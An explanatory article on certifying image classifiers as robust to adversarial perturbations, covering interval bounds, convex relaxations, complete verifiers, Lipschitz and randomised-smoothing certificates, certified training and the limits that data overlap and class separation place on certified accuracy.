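# When and why neural networks can be certified as robust

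## What does it take to certify a prediction?

A neural network that classifies images takes a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on ones that someone has altered too slightly for a viewer to notice. Security researchers and deep learning researchers discovered this problem separately. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a group around Battista Biggio framed evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, while Szegedy and co-authors observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

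A robustness certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated confidence, that no perturbation up to a given size changes a classifier's prediction on a particular input. It holds regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the network. Testing a defence by attacking it gives no such guarantee, and better attacks soon broke many defences that had survived earlier ones. Researchers can certify most of the test images for some networks and almost none for others, and a network's accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to how many they can certify.

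### What a certificate asserts

The perturbation set contains the changes an adversary may make. Most work defines it with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius ε, which limits that size. Under the l∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an l∞ radius of 2/255 lets the adversary move every pixel value by up to two of its 255 steps. Under the l2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the change, so the adversary can change a few coordinates a lot or many coordinates a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example of an l2 radius of 1.0, which could change one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

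The margin of a prediction is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, formulates certification as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin in the perturbation set. If that minimum is above zero, the prediction is robust, and if it is below zero, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size for which a given method can show that the prediction holds. It is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which may be much larger.

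Robustness and certifiability are therefore different properties, as Brau and colleagues stress. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but the certificates are worthless if those distances are tiny. A certificate also establishes only that a prediction is stable. If the network confidently misclassifies an image, a valid certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

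The standard measures count correctness as well as robustness. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the method also produces a certificate at a stated radius. This is a lower bound on the true share of predictions that are both correct and robust at that radius. Adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a strong attack, is an upper bound.

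### Bounding the margin layer by layer

Computing the exact minimum margin is hard. Katz and co-authors proved that deciding robustness is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons (units that output max(0, z) for an input z), so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Most methods instead start with a quickly computed lower bound on the minimum margin. If this bound is positive, the true minimum is also positive, and the prediction is certified.

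The cheapest such bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes one lower and one upper limit per neuron through the network. Describe the possible values at some layer by a box with centre c and radius δ, one entry of each per neuron. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns this into a new box with

centre = Wc + b, radius = |W|δ,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU layer acts on the two limits separately: the new lower limit is max(0, c − δ) and the new upper limit is max(0, c + δ). The new centre is half their sum and the new radius half their difference. Repeating these steps up to the last layer gives an interval for the margin, at a cost comparable to running the network a few times.

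Sometimes the interval is exact. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU output lies in [0, 2], and so does y. This proves that y is never negative, and no narrower interval contains every possible value of y.

A small change in the network's design can make IBP fail to certify a robust prediction. Let a single input x lie in [−0.5, 0.5], let two neurons compute the same function, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and let the margin be h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. The margin is always 0.5, so no perturbation can change the prediction. Under IBP, x + 1 lies in [0.5, 1.5], and so do h₁ and h₂, which gives each a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.5. The last layer has weights 1 and −1, so the margin gets a centre of 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Its interval is [−0.5, 1.5], and the certificate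 fails because the lower end is negative. A margin of −0.5 would require h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5 for the same x. This is impossible, but IBP doesn't rule it out because a box records only the range of each neuron, not the relation between them.

The same thing happens in networks without a deliberately duplicated neuron. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a small two-input network whose margin never drops below 0.3, while the IBP lower bound is −0.6.

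Tighter methods carry linear expressions forward instead of numbers. In the example above, x + 1 is positive over the whole perturbation set, so both ReLUs pass it through unchanged. Such a method therefore represents both h₁ and h₂ as x + 1, and the two cancel, which gives the exact margin of 0.5.

This works because both neurons are stable: each is on for every allowed input. An unstable neuron is one whose computed input bounds include zero, so that it may be on for some perturbations and off for others. Widen the range of x to [−2, 2] and x + 1 runs from −1 to 3, which makes both neurons unstable. No single linear expression describes a ReLU over such a range, because its graph has a bend at zero. Linear methods therefore use a convex relaxation, a region that contains every value the neuron can take and usually others besides. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l < 0 <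 u, the tightest convex choice is a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. Each neuron has its own triangle, so the relaxation allows h₁ = 0 together with h₂ = 0.75, and the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.25, even though the true margin is 0.5 everywhere. IBP gives a much looser bound of −2.5. Every unstable neuron adds such slack. The bounds for later layers are computed from these looser bounds, and wider bounds make more neurons in those layers unstable.

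### Splitting cases until the answer is exact

A complete verifier removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. The dominant design is branch and bound. It computes a quick bound and stops if that is enough to decide the question. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate problems. In the widened example, one split is enough. If h₁ is off, then x + 1 is negative, so h₂ is off too and the margin is 0.5. If h₁ is on, both neurons equal x + 1 and the margin is again 0.5.

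With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases to check, and verifiers run under a time limit. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) give α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound tool, 1,000 seconds per image. Li and colleagues estimate that in the early 2020s complete verifiers could in practice handle about 100,000 neurons in networks trained to be easy to verify, and about 10,000 neurons and six layers in other networks. Verifiers still compete mainly on scale and speed, the two main measures in the yearly comparison that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

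The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Li and colleagues cite two groups who used rounding errors to make supposedly complete verifiers wrongly certify networks.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A certificate can also come from a limit on how fast the scores change. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance between inputs. Under the l2 norm, a perturbation of length r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to push the leading score down and a rival's score up by the same amount d. This closes the margin by 2d and moves the score vector by only √2·d. So the margin can shrink by at most √2·L·r, and the prediction cannot change within the radius

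margin / (√2·L).

The factor √2 changes for other norms; for l∞ it is 2, with L measured in that norm. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network, which gives the scores needed to compute the margin.

Finding L is the hard part. A simple upper bound is the product of the constants of all the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's is 1. Brau and colleagues note that for a network trained in the usual way, this product is typically far larger than L, so the radius it yields is correspondingly small. Designers who want this kind of certificate build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train them to produce large margins.

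Even when L is exact, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one. If the two scores in the running example are h₁ + 0.5 and h₂, both rise by one unit for each unit of x when the neurons are on, so the score vector moves by √2 per unit of x and L = √2. The certified radius is then 0.5/(√2·√2) = 0.25, although no perturbation changes the prediction. The radius is too small because L measures only how far the scores move, not whether they move together.

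### Voting over noisy copies

Both approaches so far need to look inside the network. Randomised smoothing does not. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one, the base classifier, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returning the class that comes up most often. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's prediction holds within the l2 radius

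(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Most later work replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, because, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, explain, this avoids having to estimate two probabilities. The radius then becomes

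σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes considers a perturbation of length r and uses only the fact that the base classifier returns the top class on a share p_A of the noisy inputs. Among all classifiers consistent with that fact, the perturbation lowers the top class's probability most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. In this worst case, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture. Cohen and colleagues also show that the class probabilities alone cannot support a larger radius.

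For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so a sampling procedure has to estimate it. The original version uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate that class's probability. It then computes a lower confidence limit for p_A and uses it in the radius formula, or abstains if the limit is not above one half. With the usual settings, the chance that it returns a radius in which the smoothed classifier is not robust is at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at l2 radius 0.5, with a natural accuracy of 67%. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

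In the running example, the base classifier gives the same answer under any noise, so all 100,000 samples agree. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is roughly 0.95, which covers the original range of x. Smoothing therefore succeeds here where IBP and the Lipschitz bound both fail. However, the guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not the base classifier. The two always agree in this example, but they can differ in general.

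### Training against an attack and training against a bound

Whether any of these methods succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. Ideally, training would choose weights that minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss on any input in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so practitioners approximate it from below or above.

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below. An attack searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image, and the network trains on the perturbed image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and projects it back into the allowed perturbation set. A low loss under this attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a stronger attack might have found a worse perturbation.

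Basic certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes this from bounds on the scores, most often using IBP. Minimising it yields a network whose robustness can be proved with the same quickly computed bounds. Many recent methods combine such an upper bound with an adversarial loss. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises a weighted sum of a PGD loss and an IBP loss. This sum is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to certify the network's predictions after training.

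Networks with similar natural and adversarial accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their predictions can be certified. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues report results for PGD training and MTL-IBP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at l∞ radius 0.1. Natural accuracy is 99.47% for PGD and 99.18% for MTL-IBP, and adversarial accuracy is 98.97% and 98.44%. Certified accuracy is approximately zero for PGD and 98.37% for MTL-IBP. The zero is extrapolated from ten images, none of which the verifier certified after working for up to 1,000 seconds on each.

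### Why an input goes uncertified

An input can lack a certificate because the network misclassifies it, because a real adversarial example exists within the radius, or because the prediction is robust but the method fails to show it. *CTBENCH* reports three accuracies that roughly separate these cases. Subtracting natural accuracy from 100% gives the share of inputs that are misclassified. The drop from natural to adversarial accuracy is the share for which an attack succeeded, and the drop from adversarial to certified accuracy is the share for which neither the attack nor the certification succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the differences are as follows.

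| Training method and l∞ radius | Misclassified | Adversarial example found | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 11.3% | 16.3% | about 72% | about 0% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 32.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 56.0% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 64.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 45.7% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 35.4% |

A perfect verifier would certify very few additional images for the three networks from certified training, because nearly all of their uncertified images are either misclassified or can be flipped by an attack. Only a different network could do better on those images. The PGD network makes the fewest mistakes of the four, and it classifies nearly all of its uncertified images correctly even under attack, but the verifier cannot prove that they are robust.

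The undecided column may include both adversarial examples that no attack has found and robust predictions whose bounds are too loose to certify. As Li and colleagues point out, a "not verified" result from an incomplete method does not show which of these it is. Allowing more time does not help if the method is IBP alone, because IBP computes a fixed bound. In a complete verifier, looser bounds mean more cases to split, which takes longer and may exceed the time limit. For networks from certified training, the time limit seems to matter little. Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and found the same set of best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy, while total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

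Smoothing can also miss a true guarantee. Suppose the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%. The full formula gives a radius of about 0.36σ, but the common shortcut gives none because it only works when the top class's probability, p_A, is above one half. Using too few noise samples can also hide a guarantee. If the top class has a true probability of 0.51 and appears in 510 of 1,000 samples, the lower confidence limit is about 0.46 and the procedure abstains. With the same share of 100,000 samples, the limit is just above one half and the certified radius is very small. The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all samples agree, 100 of them support a radius of 1.5σ, while 100,000 support 3.8σ.

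## How much certified robustness do the data and the perturbation allow?

Certifying an image as both correct and robust requires a classifier that gives the right class everywhere in a neighbourhood of that image. If two classes overlap there, or lie closer together than the perturbation can reach, no such classifier exists, so a tighter bound, longer training or a larger network won't help. One estimate is that about a third of CIFAR-10 images cannot be certified for this reason, but other evidence suggests that the share is close to zero.

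### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Some errors are unavoidable even without an adversary. A small, blurred photograph could show either a cat or the back of a dog, and a classifier that has to choose will mislabel some of these photographs. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. It is the average, over all inputs, of the probability that the label is not the most likely class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, work out how much this minimum rises when the classifier must also be robust.

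Zhang and Sun treat the robustness requirement as a change in the data. They spread each example's label evenly over the ball of allowed perturbations around it, so a point within reach of several examples gets part of its label from each. This convolution replaces each class's probability density with its average over the ball, which blurs the classes together. They prove that the blurred distribution never has a lower Bayes error than the original. An l∞ radius of 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, another two-dimensional dataset whose densities change more abruptly.

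A prediction cannot stay constant over a ball that crosses the decision boundary, so Zhang and Sun find the best boundary for the blurred classes and count all the blurred probability within one radius of it as error. Farther away, they count only the probability of the less likely classes. Subtracting the total from 100% gives a ceiling on certified accuracy. For Moons, where formulas give the densities, the ceiling is 85.72%, and a network from certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, the ceiling is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they cite was 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

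Other results at this radius also lie below the ceiling. The MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* reaches 64.4%. Randomised smoothing, a quite different method whose standard certificate is for the l2 norm, reaches about the same level. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the farthest corner of the l∞ ball lies at an l2 distance of (2/255)·√3072 ≈ 0.435 from the image. An l2 certificate of that radius covers the whole l∞ ball, a conversion used in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of 62.6% for smoothing, with a natural accuracy of 78.8%. The best of the seven smoothing methods compared in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reaches 61.4%. Blum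 and colleagues leave out networks trained on extra images. A true ceiling would apply to those networks as well, because extra training data do not reduce the overlap between classes.

Adversarial training gives a reason to doubt that the agreement between these unrelated methods means they are all approaching the same limit. The ceiling applies to actual robustness, whether or not anyone can prove it, and the PGD network in *CTBENCH* classifies about 72% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 2/255. A stronger attack might lower that number, but it would have to cause errors on roughly five more images in every hundred to bring it under 67.49%.

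The calculation also depends on densities that nobody knows. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known image and adds the bumps up. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 training images are very few, and the width of the bumps largely determines how much the estimated classes overlap. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, at 3.1% to 5.2%. Ambiguous images alone would therefore limit accuracy to about 95%. The rest of the drop comes from the blurring and from the zone around the boundary, both of which depend on the estimated densities.

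Even when the densities are exact, the formula can give too low a ceiling. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from −2 to −1 and the other over the interval from 1 to 2, and the radius is 1. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the input has 100% robust accuracy, because the balls of the two classes meet only at zero. Blurring stretches the classes to the intervals from −3 to 0 and from 0 to 3, which still do not overlap. But a quarter of each blurred class lies within one radius of the boundary, so the formula gives an error of 25% and a ceiling of 75%. This ceiling is too low because the formula applies the radius twice, once in the blurring and once in the zone around the boundary, which contains only perturbed inputs. The figure of 67.49% is therefore better read as an estimate than as a proven limit.

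Any such ceiling depends on requiring the same label throughout the ball. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun relax this requirement by allowing a different prediction on a small share of each ball. The ceiling rises as the allowed share grows. They also prove that, for the best possible classifier, every input that is robust in this looser sense is fully robust within some smaller ball. The looser guarantee suits random disturbances better than adversaries, who can search for the points where the prediction differs.

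### The distances between classes

Measured distances between images suggest a much higher limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) computed the l∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the class separation.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual l∞ radius |
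|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few images (three of 73,257 in SVHN) that are very noisy or appear twice with conflicting labels.

A perfectly robust classifier for a set of points can exist if the perturbation radius is at most half the class separation. For the CIFAR-10 training set, half the separation is 0.106, or about 27/255. This is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255 and more than thirteen times the 2/255 at which Zhang and Sun estimate that a third of the images cannot be certified as robust.

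Yang and colleagues prove that the classifier exists by constructing it. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an adversary moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than 2r − r = r away from every other class, so the prediction stays the same. Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so these scores have a known Lipschitz constant, which can be used to certify the classifier's predictions.

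This classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, including those outside the training set. Yang and colleagues point out that it is therefore not the same as finding the nearest image in a finite training set. As a proof of concept, they also built neural networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these datasets. They cite two groups who used optimal transport, a way of pairing up examples from different classes, to estimate the robust error that no classifier could avoid on standard datasets. At the usual radii, the estimate was zero.

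Class separation is a worst-case statistic set by a single pair of images, but the spread of each class also matters. Suppose points are distributed evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a plane through the centre divides them into two classes. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018, so more than 99% of the points lie within 0.05 of the plane. An l2 perturbation of 0.05 can therefore flip almost every prediction, although the sphere is 2 units across. No other division into equal halves leaves fewer points this close to the boundary. If each class instead occupies a small region around one of two opposite poles, nearly every point is far from the boundary and the same perturbation flips almost no predictions. Theoretical arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable often start from data that fill their space as evenly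 as in the first case. Natural images are much more concentrated. Almost every random array of pixel values looks like noise, and pictures of cats occupy a tiny part of the space.

### Why the two answers differ

Yang and colleagues measured a finite collection in which each image has one label. An ambiguous photograph is labeled either cat or dog, and one can't tell from its distance to other images that the label could have been different. Zhang and Sun raise this objection, arguing that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, so some overlap between classes is inevitable. They also note that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Most of this disagreement must be slight, however, or their estimate of the ordinary Bayes error would be well above 5.2%.

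A density estimate has the opposite bias. If it is built from bumps with long tails, such as Gaussians, it gives every class some probability everywhere, so the estimated classes overlap even if the real ones don't. Classes also overlap in a theoretical example by Tsipras and co-authors, in which any highly accurate classifier has low adversarial accuracy. Most of the input features in that example come from Gaussian distributions, whose tails overlap however far apart their centers are.

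Yang and colleagues concede that their theorem covers all possible inputs, while their measurements cover only samples. With unlimited data, images of different classes might come arbitrarily close. If so, such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, where high robust accuracy should still be possible. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so this seems the stronger position for explaining benchmark results. Overlap may matter for a system used on blurred or unusual images, but it is hard to see how it could explain failures on a third of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

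A robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can learn it from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of two-class problems. In each problem, the sign of one coordinate always equals the label, so a linear rule is perfectly accurate. The other coordinates also determine the label, through a rule that differs from problem to problem. A classifier that uses this second rule is perfectly robust at any radius below 1, because the rule depends only on the signs of these coordinates, which such a perturbation cannot flip. But the learner sees labels only for the sign patterns in its sample, and it cannot infer from them how the rule labels other patterns. Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, which is barely better than guessing.

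Real images are surely less extreme than this family, but Yang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. The three most robust training methods they tested, all variants of adversarial training, had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without an attack. They tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, on two datasets. It narrowed the gaps for two of these methods and improved test accuracy. They conclude that the usual loss of accuracy in robust training comes from the methods and not from the data.

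### What certified training costs

Certified training loses even more accuracy than adversarial training. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared the two on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in many more classes. They tested four kinds of certified training: COAP, which uses the tightest relaxation of the four; CROWN-IBP, which combines a tight linear relaxation with IBP; plain IBP; and Fast-IBP, a version that needs less training time. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, rather than with certificates, so any gap in the results reflects the networks themselves and not a failure to prove their robustness.

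The table shows the adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | COAP | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| l∞, 4/255 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| l∞, 8/255 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| l2, 9/255 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| l2, 36/255 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 15.1 |
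| l2, 72/255 | 61.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 22.8 | 10.0 |

At an l∞ radius of 2/255, the best certified method is about 5 points behind adversarial training in adversarial accuracy and about 17 points behind in natural accuracy. At an l2 radius of 36/255, the gaps are 15 and almost 25 points, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, where COAP was too computationally demanding to run, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found gaps of up to 20 points in adversarial accuracy and 35 points in natural accuracy, at radii of only 1/255 for l∞ and 5/255 for l2.

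The exception is MNIST under l∞ perturbations, where Fast-IBP has higher adversarial accuracy than adversarial training. It reaches 98.3% against 97.9% at radius 0.1, and 89.6% against 67.9% at radius 0.4, where COAP falls to 19.4%. Half the class separation of the MNIST training set is 0.37, so at radius 0.4 no classifier can be robust on both images of the closest pair from different classes. One such pair evidently has little effect on the overall accuracy. Under l2 perturbations, adversarial training has the higher adversarial accuracy on MNIST too, by 6.5 points at radius 0.75.

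Which relaxation works best depends on the perturbation set. Training usually works better with loose interval bounds than with tighter ones, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the reverse for l2 perturbations and for small l∞ radii on CIFAR-10. COAP is the best certified method in all the l2 rows of the table, by a wide margin, and at the smallest l∞ radius. At an l2 radius of 36/255, COAP has an adversarial accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 15.1% for Fast-IBP and 10% for a classifier that always predicts the same class.

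The shape of the l2 ball may explain part of this. If the first layer only rotates the input, an l2 perturbation of length r can move any one of the 3,072 outputs by r, but only if the others stay fixed. A box allows every output to move by r at once, which gives a change of l2 length r·√3072, or about 55r. Under l∞, an adversary can change every coordinate of an image by the full radius at once, so a box describes the initial perturbation set exactly. COAP tracks relations between neurons and can rule out many of the combinations that a box allows. Its relaxation is very tight at small radii but loosens as the radius grows, which is consistent with its drop to last place at an l∞ radius of 8/255.

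### Radius, separation and direction

To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used synthetic data. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and the sphere determines its class. The class separation is the difference between the two radii. The shortest way to change a point's class is to move it straight towards the other sphere, and the most robust boundary is a third sphere halfway between the two. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 points, using either adversarial training or COAP.

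De Bartolomeis and colleagues first kept the separation at 20 and increased the l2 radius of the perturbation. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every radius below 10, yet COAP fell further behind adversarial training as the radius grew, both with and without an attack. The gap also grew on CIFAR-10, where the table shows COAP less than 2 points behind at an l2 radius of 9/255 and more than 24 points behind at 72/255. They doubt that a shortage of data explains COAP's failure on the spheres, since 500 examples are plenty for such a simple problem in ten dimensions.

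Bringing the spheres closer together with the perturbation radius fixed at 4 had a similar effect, increasing COAP's deficit to 30 points in natural accuracy and 35 points under attack. A smaller separation makes the task harder for any method, but certified training suffers more because it guards against a region larger than the true perturbation set. When the classes are close, the extra part of this region can cross the best boundary, and the network then trains on impossible perturbations that belong on the other side. This experiment can't be repeated on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, because the distance between their classes can't be adjusted.

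The third experiment changed the directions in which the adversary could move. De Bartolomeis and colleagues drew k random directions at right angles to each other and allowed perturbations of up to a fixed length along any one of them. The more directions there are, the closer the nearest one comes to the shortest path to the boundary. They call this closeness alignment and measure it as the average cosine of the angle between that path and the nearest allowed direction. Because each direction is a line, they could search it directly instead of relying on an attack. At the largest k, COAP was up to 25 points behind in natural accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy on the spheres. On CIFAR-10, it was up to 15 points behind in natural accuracy and 5 in robust accuracy.

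The effect on CIFAR-10 may be smaller because of the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, ten directions at right angles always include one whose cosine with the shortest path is at least 0.32. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.018. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate alignment, because each additional direction makes the perturbation set larger as well as better aligned.

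### The role of unstable neurons

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that unstable neurons, which loosen a relaxation's bounds, are the common link between these factors. They counted the unstable neurons at each stage of COAP training and summed the counts. The total rose with the radius and the alignment of the perturbation set, and fell as the classes moved apart.

Their explanation is geometric. A ReLU network builds its decision boundary out of flat pieces that join where neurons switch on or off. If the classes are far apart and the radius is small, a few large pieces can separate them with a wide margin. The boundary needs many small pieces when the perturbation sets of opposite classes almost touch, because it has to follow the narrow gap between them. More of the switching points then fall inside the perturbation sets of training examples, where each one makes a neuron unstable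 and loosens the bound. Training against the looser bound smooths the network more than the task requires. The spheres are a clear case, because approximating a round boundary in a narrow gap takes many flat pieces.

The evidence for this account is correlational. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot change the number of unstable neurons in a network while holding everything else fixed. Some other factor that makes the task difficult for a network might increase both its number of unstable neurons and its error.

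### Whether later methods have closed the gap

The gap has narrowed since these experiments, which did not include methods such as MTL-IBP that combine an attack with interval bounds. In *CTBENCH*, at an l∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP is about 16 points behind PGD training in adversarial accuracy and 21 points behind in natural accuracy, while MTL-IBP is about 5 and 10 points behind. Some of the improvement also comes from training the older methods better. Plain IBP has an adversarial accuracy of about 56% in *CTBENCH*, compared with 47.4% in the experiments of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, so their figures overstate how much accuracy a network must lose when it is trained with IBP.

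At larger radii, certified training sometimes gives higher adversarial accuracy than adversarial training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data and tested it with AutoAttack. At 8/255, adversarial accuracy was 40.1% with training against a ten-step PGD attack and 29.4% with plain IBP. At 16/255, the two were nearly level, at about 21% and 22%. At 24/255, IBP was ahead, with 16.7% against 15.1%. The crossover point varies with the set-up. De Palma and colleagues note that in *CTBENCH*, several certified methods were already ahead of PGD training at 8/255.

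They also tested Exp-IBP, which multiplies a power of the adversarial loss by a power of the IBP loss, and tuned it for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 38.4%, less than 2 points behind PGD training, but interval bounds could not certify any of its predictions. Plain IBP was 9 points less accurate under attack, but the same bounds gave it a certified accuracy of 29.0%. Exp-IBP thus came close to adversarial training by giving up the property that makes IBP networks easy to certify.

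IBP's advantage over PGD training at large radii does not carry over to the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, where PGD training reached an adversarial accuracy of 6.2% at 24/255 and IBP reached 3.8%. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes (100 instead of 10). Even on CIFAR-10, IBP leads only at radii where both methods do badly. Its adversarial accuracy of 16.7% at 24/255 is less than 7 points above the 10% a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

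## Why can a robust network fail to be certified?

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network resists attack on most test images at a radius of 2/255, yet a leading verifier certifies almost none of them. PGD training may fail to find networks that are both that robust and easy to certify, or no such networks may exist. Existence theorems favour the first explanation, even for interval bounds, the loosest of the common relaxations.

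### What interval bounds can certify in principle

Many different networks can compute the same function, and IBP gives different bounds for each. In the earlier example where IBP failed, the network subtracted one neuron from an identical one and added 0.5. A network that always outputs 0.5 computes the same function, and IBP certifies it. So the question is whether every robust classifier can be written as a network that IBP can certify.

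Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region in a way that also makes their IBP bounds nearly exact. For any positive tolerance, there is a finite ReLU network whose IBP bounds lie within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box in the region. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem.

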